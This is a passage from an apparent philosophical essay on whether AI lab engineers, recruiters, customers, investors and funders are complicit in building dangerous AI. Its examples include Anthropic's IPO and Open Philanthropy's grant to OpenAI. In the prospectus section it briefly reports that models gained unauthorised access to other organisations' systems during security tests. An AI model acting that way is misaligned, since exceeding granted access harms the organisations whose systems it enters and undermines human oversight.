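Part of a contribution's size is its centrality. To work it out, one lists every way in which the wrong might come about, with its probability, and picks out those in which the wrong could not happen without the contribution. Centrality is the total probability of those paths divided by the total for all paths. Suppose that a dangerous model can arrive in three ways: an engineer's own lab builds it first (probability 0.5), a rival American lab does (0.3), or a Chinese lab does (0.2). If the engineer is essential to the first path and irrelevant to the others, the engineer's centrality is

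0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5.

Few engineers are that important. If the lab would have failed without a particular engineer in only 1% of the cases in which it comes first, that engineer's centrality falls to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The more easily the lab could replace the engineer, the lower the figure, but any real chance of being essential keeps it above zero. Lepora and Goodin make the same point about a firing squad, where each marksman's shot is potentially essential because the other guns might have jammed. They judge contributions by what people could have expected beforehand, so it makes no difference that the guns all worked.

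An engineer's centrality also depends on how the wrong is described. If the wrong is that somebody builds a dangerous model, all three paths count, and an engineer who is essential to the first has a centrality of 0.5. If the wrong is that this lab builds one, only the first path counts, and the same engineer's centrality is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The narrower description suits a charge of complicity better, because the engineer works for this lab and not its rivals. Centrality is only a share, so halving all three probabilities would not change it. The chance of the wrong happening at all therefore has to be assessed separately.

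For Lepora and Goodin, a contribution also counts for more if few further steps separate it from the wrong, or if nobody can reverse its effects, as when a lab publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy. It also matters who made the plan. One scientist might help to plan a nuclear bomb while another does a technical job on it to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Both are complicit, but their roles are very different.

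### Four jobs at one lab

Suppose a lab is wronging the public by building and releasing a dangerous model, and four of its employees know this and could find work elsewhere. One researches pretraining, the stage at which a model gains its general abilities from huge amounts of data. Another works on safety, using methods that also make the model easier to sell. The other two are a recruiter and a cook in the staff canteen. The table shows roughly what each theory implies about their complicity.

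| | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Complicit | Complicit if the work improved the model | Heavily to blame |
| Safety researcher | Complicit if the work is a part of building the product | Complicit if the work helped the release and nothing justified it | Possibly a large contribution, but little shared purpose |
| Recruiter | Complicit | Complicit through the people hired | Further from the wrong, but perhaps more central than many engineers |
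| Cook | Barely, if at all | Complicit only if the meals helped the work along | Almost no blame |

The pretraining researcher is the clearest case, and the only doubt is whether "accomplice" is too weak a word. In a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish accomplices from co-principals, who commit the wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. If creating the model is part of the wrong, because the model might escape or do damage before release, the people who train it are co-principals. If only the release is wrong, they are accomplices to a decision that the lab's leaders make.

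The safety researcher is harder to judge, because the same work can reduce one danger and increase another. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably prevents some accidents, but it also gives the lab a better product and more money for the next model. Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities and does nothing about the world's vulnerability to dangerous technologies. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that, on certain assumptions, safety work makes things worse. If an AI system is bound to fail eventually, making it safer may only let it become more powerful before it fails. These arguments are weaker against work that gives a lab reason to stop, such as a test that reveals a dangerous ability, than against work that removes an obstacle to selling the model.

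On Gardner's view, a safety researcher can answer the charge of complicity by showing that the work prevented something worse and was done for that reason. Lepora and Goodin would accept that the job might be right on balance, but would still want the researcher to admit contributing to a wrong. Under Pauer-Studer's test, a researcher can truthfully claim to make AI safe only if the lab will act on what safety researchers find. The claim can be true if, for example, the lab would delay a release because of a bad result. A researcher whose lab would release the model whatever the result is more like Morgen, doing careful and even brave work in an institution that has made the work's purpose impossible to achieve.

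The recruiter doesn't work on the model, and other people's choices come between a hire and a release. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, this counts in the recruiter's favour. But a recruiter who persuades a gifted researcher to leave another field for AI may contribute more than most of the lab's engineers. Gardner would trace that contribution through the researcher's work, as he traces the client's through the hitman. Kutz would need less tracing, because finding people to build the model is plainly part of the project of building it.

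The cook is a test case for all three theories. Gardner's causal condition does little to protect the cook from blame, since free lunches keep engineers at their desks and so presumably speed up their work a little. Gardner would need to appeal to the cook's knowledge or intentions, which he mostly leaves aside. Kutz can say that cooking makes sense without reference to AI, since the cook could do the same job at a bank, whereas Miriam's research made sense only as part of a weapons programme. But a payroll clerk or an office electrician could say the same, and so perhaps could a programmer who maintains the lab's general-purpose software. Lepora and Goodin don't need this distinction, because they can accept that the cook contributes and still put the blame so close to zero that it isn't worth mentioning.

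### Whether customers are complicit too

If a cook can be complicit, perhaps every paying customer is too. Subscribers fund the next model, and many of them know what the labs' own leaders say about the danger. Under Kutz's original principle, customers are mostly not complicit, because buying a product is not normally a way of taking part in making it. Lawson (2013) would widen that principle from intentional to knowing participation, still without requiring any causal contribution, which makes it much harder to say who is complicit. Lepora and Goodin's theory applies to customers more directly. A subscription is like the donation to the Boy Scouts, except that the subscriber knows, or ought to know, that the project is wrong.

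A theory can count nearly everyone as complicit and still be useful for assigning blame, because on Lepora and Goodin's view complicity means only having a case to answer, and some people can answer it easily. A customer who pays $240 a year to a lab with revenue of, say, $50 billion provides about one part in 200 million of that revenue. A pretraining researcher may be one of a few hundred people on whom the model depends. Calling both complicit is misleading only if we ignore this difference in scale.

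Climate change raises the same difficulty. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (Williams, 2018) calls the citizens of rich countries complicit in the damage even though they cannot live ordinary lives without adding to it. Williams does not think that guilt, blame or punishment fits them well, because they have so few ways to avoid taking part. He also insists that complicity comes in degrees, from everyday consumers to people determined to extract the last fossil fuels.

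Many users of AI, such as office workers whose employers require it, may eventually be excused because they cannot avoid using it. This excuse is much weaker for researchers, who can usually find other work. A researcher may tell critics that they use the product too. The critics may be complicit as well, but a researcher's blame for a shared wrong does not shrink because other people are also to blame.

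## The defence of being a cog in the machine

A lab employee can admit to contributing to a wrong and still argue that the blame belongs higher up. People who call themselves cogs in a machine usually mean that they only followed instructions, saw only their own part of the work, and had no power over the whole. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, an executive who knows all about the risks may be right that no one company can stop the race, while a contractor who could easily have refused a job may never have been told what it was for.

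### Instructions, ignorance and powerlessness

Instructions excuse someone who has no real choice about following them, or who has good reason to trust the person giving them. A nurse who gives the dose a doctor prescribed is not to blame for an error that only another doctor could have spotted, but is to blame if the dose was obviously lethal. The heads of the labs have described the danger of advanced AI in public, so it is not a hidden error of this kind. Instructions also explain only why an engineer did one task rather than another, not why the engineer works for the lab at all. Executives, who give the instructions, can hardly use this excuse, although they may point to pressure from investors.

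Ignorance excuses people who could not reasonably have known better. If a lab conceals a failed safety test from most of its staff, an engineer who was not told about it is not to blame for failing to act on the result. Few researchers could claim to be as ignorant of the danger in general. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier companies regularly discuss with colleagues how AI might improve itself, and that their superiors encourage these discussions. A cleaner or an accountant at the same company may never hear one. Managers who divide up the work so that nobody sees the whole have less claim to this excuse than their staff.

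Almost everyone in the industry can plead powerlessness over the AI race as a whole. But this excuses a data engineer only for failing to stop the race, not for their own work, which they have some power over.

### Arendt's question

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* in 1964, after reporting on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. She agrees that "cog" is a fair description of an official in a bureaucracy, which has to be able to replace anyone who leaves. She thinks Hitler was the only exception in Nazi Germany. Someone studying the system can therefore accept that if one official had refused, another would have done the work. But a court tries a person, not a system, and it asks a defendant who claims to have been a mere cog: why "did you become a cog or continue to be a cog"?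 To shift the blame, the defendant has to name other people, who may then have to stand trial too.

Arendt also thinks that "obedience" is the wrong word for what such people do. A child obeys, but an adult who follows a leader is supporting that leader, who could achieve nothing alone. The right question to ask them is therefore "Why did you support?" She treats the system as a mitigating circumstance, like poverty in a criminal case, but not as an excuse.

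She does accept complete powerlessness as an excuse, but she applies it to people who withdrew from public life under the Nazis and whom others later called irresponsible for it. By this reasoning, an engineer can claim the excuse only after resigning.

Arendt may be too quick to treat obedience as support. Nobody in a large organisation can check everything, and a pilot who trusts the mechanics is not being careless. Leaving safety to others is reasonable as long as they are competent and have the authority to act. An engineer who relies on a lab's safety team therefore needs some reason to think the lab listens to the team.

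### How far the comparison goes

Comparing lab employees with Nazi officials is unfair in several ways. The officials took part in the deliberate murder of millions, whereas lab employees help to create a risk of disputed size, and what they build may also save lives. AI work is also legal, and is done in countries where voters can change the law. Arendt discusses the rule that soldiers must disobey "manifestly unlawful" orders, and argues that it was of little use in Nazi Germany, where murder was the law. AI employees have a milder version of this problem, because their instructions look harmless. For example, a request to make training 3% more efficient could also be made at a weather service.

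Arendt also held that anyone who took part in public life under totalitarian rule was implicated in the regime's crimes. Nothing similar is true of people who live in a country with an AI industry, or even of most people who work with computers.

On the other hand, lab employees are much freer to refuse. Arendt describes people who chose to die when the regime tried to force them to take part. An engineer who leaves a frontier lab usually gives up a high salary and finds another job. The comparison therefore exaggerates both the wrong that lab employees do and the pressure on them to do it.

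Arendt asked why a person became a cog, or remained one. Her question still applies to AI developers, and some may have a good answer. A developer might say that they thought the work would do more good than harm, or that they were there to make the model safer. "I was only a cog" doesn't answer the question, because being easy to replace is not a reason to take a job or stay in it.

### How responsibility gets lost in AI companies

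Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). Most agreed that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the components and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

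Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without understanding the others. To them, the engineer with the translation demos seemed to be stating what he took to be facts rather than making excuses. But engineers could see more of the consequences of their work when they stepped outside their jobs. When friends asked one of them whether his work helped drones kill people, he felt unable to deny it. This suggests that some of the ignorance was a work habit that a person could overcome by asking a few questions. Staff at frontier labs also have less excuse for feeling distant from how their work is used, because the labs build both the models and many of the products that use them.

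More recent research casts doubt on whether engineers can safely leave ethics to a specialist team. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements and press reports. All four had visible ethics or safety oversight, but it was often only advisory and lacked the authority to change major decisions when the company was in a hurry. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression". The study cannot show that competition caused the weakness, because all four companies were under competitive pressure and Frimpong chose them partly for their public disputes. One researcher coded all the sources and had no access to internal decisions, and the evidence of conflict at Microsoft was thinner than at Google or OpenAI.

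*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) points the same way, drawing on a much larger body of work: 161 studies of people working in the industry, published up to August 2025. It found progress, with more specialised roles and more routine testing for bias, but more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the review is a poor guide to Chinese labs.

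Companies can also organise work so that nobody has to answer for the result. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of whom had a technical background, and identified 20 conditions that hinder accountability. These include the spread of responsibility across teams and levels of management, and "nominal responsibility", where the person formally in charge lacks the authority to intervene. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

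Some of these conditions cannot be fixed. For example, nobody can punish software in a way that it would feel. But Nguyen and colleagues think that a company can deal with the spread of responsibility among its staff by clearly deciding who is responsible for what and keeping a record. If executives could do this and don't, the resulting confusion adds to their blame. A lack of accountability also doesn't mean that nobody is to blame. If six people have the key to a safe and the money disappears, somebody took it, even though it may be impossible to hold anyone to account.

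Nguyen and colleagues took their interviews from a broader project, and one unusually autonomous agent cannot show how common the 20 conditions are. Interviews record how people describe their work, so they cannot show whether an engineer who says "That wasn't my job" had no chance to act or preferred not to.

### What should make blame rise

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among companies according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Mostly the same factors matter for individuals, along with how easily they could leave. One way to test whether a factor matters is to imagine two people who differ only in that factor.

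Rank alone does not make someone more to blame. The head of catering may outrank most of a lab's engineers without being more to blame for its models. Senior people usually deserve more blame because they know more and decide more, but some do neither. A head of safety who cannot delay a release is less to blame for it than the executive who ordered it. But the head of safety may still be to blame for letting an impressive title reassure staff and the public that somebody is in control.

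Discretion passes. If one researcher chooses a dangerous method and another uses it on instructions, the one who chose had more opportunity to do something safer. Knowledge passes too, and junior people sometimes know the most. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study inspected videos for a project that would track garment workers, and saw that their shifts ran from six in the morning to nine at night. She may have been the only person on her team who had looked at the footage, which gave her a reason to object that her colleagues did not have. (Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.)

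Pay affects a developer's responsibility only indirectly. If two engineers do the same work and one earns twice as much after bargaining harder, the better-paid engineer does no more harm. But high pay makes it easier to save enough to leave, and it can be a poor reason to stay. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching site at the University of Texas, cites a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked why he kept building it, he answered that in the meantime, "I get to have a nice house and car".

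The hardship of leaving a job can be a real excuse for staying. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Debts, dependants and work visas made it harder to act on a concern, while savings made it easier, and some needed seniority to get a transfer to another project. The study recruited people who already had concerns, so it cannot show how common these obstacles are. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the software founder Andrew Duca also mentions the fear of not finding another job, and "golden handcuffs", the benefits that keep well-paid people from leaving. Giving up the chance to become rich is not a hardship in the way that being unable to pay the rent is.

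People can also persuade themselves that they have no choice. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues when job hunting. Some had moral doubts about companies but defended applying to them, saying unethical workplaces were impossible to avoid. One would have taken "an internship from Satan" to escape homelessness. The sample is too small to represent all students.

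These factors often go together, since senior staff tend to know more, decide more, earn more and find new jobs more easily. Adding blame for rank and pay on top of blame for knowledge, discretion and ease of exit would count the same facts twice.

### A senior researcher and a junior engineer

The cog's three claims are not much help to a senior researcher who decides what a lab's next model will learn to do, and who chooses to train it to carry out AI research on its own. In this example, executives have told the researcher to beat a rival's model, but not how. The researcher has seen the test results, understands why the ability is dangerous, and could live for years on savings. The researcher cannot stop the race, but could choose a different ability to train, or insist on more safety tests before the work continues. If the researcher argued for a safer plan and lost, the executives would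 bear more of the blame for the decision, but the researcher would still have to explain carrying it out.

A junior engineer at the same lab maintains the data pipelines, which collect and prepare text for training. The engineer supports a family and is on a work visa tied to the job. Widder, Zhen and colleagues interviewed someone who described how Indian engineers in the United States who lost a job had to find another very quickly or leave the country, so they took whatever was available. The junior engineer has no say in what the model learns and never sees the safety tests, but has read what the lab's leaders say about the danger.

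Lepora and Goodin's formula for complicity helps to compare the two. Assume that neither wants to endanger anyone, so that the part of the formula for shared purpose is zero, and set the badness of the wrong at 100. With invented figures for how responsible each person is for contributing and how much they contribute, the result is:

| | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
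| Senior researcher | 0.9 | 100 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Junior engineer | 0.5 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The researcher is 90 times as much to blame as the engineer, mostly because the researcher contributes 50 times as much. The engineer's visa and lack of information account for the rest. If the engineer gained permanent residence and learned everything the researcher knows, the engineer's responsibility might rise to 0.9, the same as the researcher's. That would raise the engineer's blame only to 0.09, still a fiftieth of the researcher's.

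The visa excuses the engineer for staying only while leaving would be ruinous. The engineer can look for another sponsor without resigning first, and the excuse becomes much weaker if the engineer turns down a similar job at a safer company because it pays less. The visa also doesn't excuse everything the engineer does at work. Suppose the engineer discovers that the pipeline is feeding the model instructions for making a biological weapon, which the safety team believes it has removed. Telling the safety team might not harm the engineer at all, and in that case the visa is no excuse for keeping quiet.

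A low rank can spare the engineer blame for plans that other people made and for facts that those people concealed. But the pipeline is still the engineer's own work, and they still have to explain why they kept it running once they could afford to stop.

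## Investors and philanthropic funders

Engineers contribute labour to the race, and funders pay for that labour and for the computers, although some investors' money never reaches a lab. Money is easier to replace than a gifted researcher, so "someone else would have done it" is a more plausible defence for an investor than for an engineer.

### New capital and traded shares

A lab gets money when it receives a grant or sells new shares, but not when investors trade existing shares among themselves. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling stock to the public. In it, Anthropic offered new shares alongside shares that existing holders were selling, and noted that it would receive nothing from the holders' sales. As Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), buyers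 paid nearly $120 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. About $2 billion went to existing holders, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. The public paid $83 a share in the offering, while someone who bought at the close on 20 November paid $88.91, all of it to another investor.

Later trades still help the lab indirectly. To raise another $10 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares at $83 but only 112 million at $88.91. Early investors also buy new shares because they expect to sell them to later buyers. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth $25 billion after the first week of trading, as Dina reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). Together, the people who trade a lab's shares therefore help to finance labs, even though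 no single trade does.

New capital can also add less than its face value. Google's $10 billion purchase used half of the $20 billion in financing that it had already offered Anthropic, subject to conditions. The chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier commitment. The two companies gave Anthropic $12.5 billion sooner and with fewer conditions, which has some value in a race, but they did not increase the total they were willing to provide.

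### How much divestment changes

Investors who sell their shares in protest hope to raise the company's cost of capital, the return investors demand for supplying money. The finance economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) and found it too small to change companies' investment decisions. They calculated that protesting investors would need to control more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point.

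The effect is small because other investors buy what the objectors sell, and they need only a slightly higher return to hold a little more of one stock. In a standard model of share prices, the increase in the cost of capital is approximately

*m* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *s* × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rather than safe assets, *d* is the fraction of wealth owned by investors who refuse to hold the targeted shares, *s* is those shares' fraction of the market, and *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. Suppose *m* is 6%, investors with a fifth of all wealth boycott the AI labs, the labs make up 1% of the market, and *ρ* is 0.7. The increase is 6% × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.51, or about 0.008 percentage points. On $117 billion, that would cost about $9 million a year. The formula assumes that the labs' shares are as volatile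 as the market. If they were twice as volatile, the cost would quadruple to $36 million, which is still trivial for a company with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due within a year.

These models describe large markets with many willing buyers. A start-up raising its first money may know only a few investors who understand its work, and one refusal could set it back by months. The models also leave out any effect a public boycott might have on recruitment or the law.

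### What owners have to answer for

If only outcomes matter, buying a few listed shares is close to harmless, and buying new shares in a young company is much more serious. But people also seem to dislike the way such shareholders profit from harm. An investor who buys second-hand shares in a company that poisons a river makes no difference to the people downstream, but has arranged to profit from poisoning them. Profit alone can't be the problem, since a glazier who repairs windows after a riot is not complicit in the riot. Unlike the glazier, the shareholder has chosen a stake in the business that does the damage, and gains if the damage continues. This objection applies equally to new and traded shares. An investor can answer part of it by giving the profits away, but that does not undo any help the money gave the company.

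Ownership may also bring duties. Business ethicists usually ask what a company owes its stakeholders, such as its staff, neighbours and investors. In *Stakeholder Duties* (2012), Martin Sandbu examined what stakeholders owe, particularly the moral responsibility of investors. One answer is that owners must use whatever control they have. Selling a dog that bites people to a careless neighbour does not solve the problem, and selling a lab's shares to someone indifferent to safety may not either. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise recommend that investors keep their shares and use their rights of control.

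That advice is of little use to most shareholders in Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. That share is enough to elect three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects the other four. An investor who knows this can't justify buying shares by promising to vote for caution. Google and Amazon, which own 13.4% and 14.6% of the company, hold shares with no general vote, but big suppliers can have influence through contracts that set conditions on Anthropic's financing. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, a supplier that could make its financing depend on safety bears more responsibility than someone who owns a few shares.

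### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A grant gives a lab new capital without requiring it to give up shares, though the lab may give up something else, such as a board seat. In March 2017 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response to OpenAI's inquiry about money for safety research.

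Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected that a role inside OpenAI would let Karnofsky encourage research on alignment and on future policy problems. The published reasoning does not include faster AI progress as a possible harm. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to look for evidence of what the grant achieved, though they don't make it a mistake.

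The blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, it must have gained something else from the grant, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing. Defenders of the grant have since argued that OpenAI would have existed without it, and would probably have raised its next round sooner or got more from its first funders. Others reply that with less money, OpenAI might have run fewer experiments or accepted worse terms, so the grant may have sped it up. Karnofsky has accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

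If the defenders are right that the money hardly mattered, the critics' point about public backing becomes more important. Other funders could have supplied $30 million, but few could have reassured people worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work. Open Philanthropy aimed partly to give safety research more legitimacy by working with a leading lab, and the lab could gain legitimacy from the partnership too.

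Before renewing its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's own involvement was helping it become one. This was a fair test, though outsiders can't easily apply the second half. OpenAI later confirmed that Karnofsky was on its board, but people who defend his work there say that confidentiality prevents them from describing it. The grant may have been a reasonable bet given what anyone could have known in 2017. To show that, Open Philanthropy would have had to weigh the danger of speeding up OpenAI against the influence it hoped to gain.

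### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, invested in AI because he thought it was dangerous. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. His fund came to own about 1% of DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He had mixed feelings about it, because a lab focused on safety seemed good but another competitor could speed up the race. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors. If Amodei was still looking, Tallinn's money may have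 been a little harder to replace.

By 2023 Tallinn thought his plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter asking labs to pause for six months, but neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic replied that its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it much more careful than its rivals, but he was not sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

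Tallinn has since defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have stopped them, and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. His donations grow with his wealth, and they are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well. He admits that he could not easily sell shares in a private company, so the money might come too late if the danger arrived soon. Anthropic's listing should make selling easier.

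Tallinn also concedes that his critics have a point if investors should choose as though setting a policy for everyone in a similar position. One worried investor's refusal may achieve nothing, but refusal by a whole community might have left Anthropic with fewer backers and recruits. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. Dai does not base this decision on the idea that similar people's choices are correlated, and doubts that many people reason alike enough for that idea to apply. Tallinn had also worried about signalling approval. He thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known to care about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, in which case his reputation may have helped the lab more than his money did.

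### When careful money displaces careless money

Whether Tallinn's hope of displacing careless money is reasonable depends on how much the lab raises and where the displaced money goes. Suppose a lab wants $100 million and careless investors would supply all of it. If a careful investor puts in $40 million and the lab still stops at $100 million, it has no more to spend than before. If it accepts all $140 million, the careful investor has displaced nobody and has made the lab bigger. Even if the lab stops at $100 million, the careless investors still have $40 million, which they may put into a more dangerous lab.

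The careful investor must also get something a careless one would not have asked for, such as a right to delay a release, and still have it when it matters. This creates a tension in Tallinn's position, because if founders can easily raise money elsewhere, his investment did little harm but also gave the lab little reason to listen to him. The $124 million he helped raise is about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic kept from its listing. Once others are eager to fund a lab, a small early investor can still have influence through a board seat or a contract clause, but not through the lab's need for cash.

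An investor with no influence over a lab may still do good by donating the profits to safety research, much as MacAskill's petrochemical engineer donates from a salary. This is a defence of earning to give, so anyone who relies on it should be able to say how much they have given. It is separate from the wider claim that a careful lab should compete to keep a worse one from leading.

### What Anthropic told its buyers

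Anthropic warned buyers of its new shares that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section was 69,800 words long. In that section, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and acknowledged that its models might improve faster than its safety measures.

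Anthropic wrote the risk warnings in its IPO prospectus for potential investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage explaining that unsafe development could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation, and so "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. In fairness, companies write prospectuses to tell investors about risks to their investment.

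For the same reason, the warnings cannot relieve Anthropic of responsibility to the public. Investors who accept a risk to their own savings cannot also accept a risk of death on behalf of people who own no shares. It is as if Häggström's taxi driver had warned the taxi's owners about the jump instead of asking the passengers. Disclosure adds to the investors' responsibility, because they now know what they are paying for, but it does not reduce Anthropic's.

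The buyers' contributions differ greatly. Someone who put $10,000 into new shares supplied about one 12-millionth of the money Anthropic kept. A saver whose pension fund bought shares probably did not choose to buy them. The seven companies in the private sale supplied more than a fifth of the money raised, and five of them also contribute by selling chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. A shareholder who demands faster releases cannot claim that Anthropic's directors must put profit first, because the company is a public benefit corporation. It has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

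### Employees who own shares

Employees who take part of their pay in shares are also investors. When an engineer accepts $200,000 in new shares instead of cash, the lab has $200,000 more to spend on computers, just as if the engineer had taken the cash and bought new shares with it. Because outside investors supply billions, this funding usually contributes much less to the lab than the engineer's work does.

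The shares may matter more for their effect on the engineer's judgement. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of stock, and delaying a model for more safety tests would cut the share price by 10%. The delay would cost the engineer $300,000, even if the engineer has a fixed salary and no say in the release. This is a good reason for a lab to give the final decision on a dangerous model to someone without such a stake, though it does not show that the engineer will judge the tests dishonestly.

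Anthropic also planned to give employees other than its founders a power that ordinary investors lack, through a special class of shares that pay nothing but carry votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An employee who helped overrule the trust to speed up a release would share responsibility for that decision, however junior they were.

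An engineer who resigns from a lab in protest but keeps their shares still profits if the lab wins the race. Selling the shares ends that financial interest but, as with any divestment, costs the lab almost nothing. Giving the proceeds to people who work on reducing AI risk would probably do more good than the sale itself.

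## Whether sincere disbelief in the danger excuses

An engineer who owns millions of dollars' worth of a lab's shares may sincerely come to believe that the lab's models are safe. The engineer has heard the warnings and thinks they are wrong, unlike a cleaner or accountant whom nobody told about the danger. If the models did cause a catastrophe, the engineer could truthfully say, "I didn't think they would," but whether that would be an excuse depends on how the engineer came to think so.

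### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has heard that it may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thinks he would be just as guilty if the ship had come home safely. Häggström judges the physicists of the Manhattan Project in the same way.

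Clifford considers the objection that only the shipowner's action was wrong, not his belief, since an owner who is certain that his ship is sound can still have her inspected. Clifford agrees that the owner should do so, but adds that a man who already believes something, or wants to, cannot investigate it fairly. That is a good argument for letting outsiders test a lab's models. Clifford also argues that a man too busy to study the evidence should not form a belief.

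Clifford's general conclusion, that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, is too strict. Someone who expects their football team to win, without any evidence, wrongs nobody. To condemn the shipowner, we need only a narrower rule, that people must find out properly how big a risk is before they risk other people's lives. Accusers have a similar duty. In Clifford's other example, campaigners on an island accuse a religious group of stealing children, when a fair inquiry would have shown that the group was innocent. Clifford thinks the campaigners would have been wrong to make the charge even if it had happened to be true. So a critic who calls an engineer's doubts dishonest needs more evidence about that engineer than a high salary.

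### Must blame begin with a knowing wrong?

Holly Smith gave the problem its modern form in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). She separates an earlier failure to inquire, which she calls the "benighting act", from the later wrong done in ignorance. In her example, a doctor who has not read a recent medical journal that described the risk gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. The doctor did what seemed best at the time, so it is unclear whether the doctor is to blame for the blindness or only for neglecting the journal. If the doctor is to blame only for neglecting the journal, then a developer who ignored the evidence about a dangerous model is no more to blame than an equally careless colleague whose model happened to be safe.

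Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argue that ignorance excuses far more often than people suppose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

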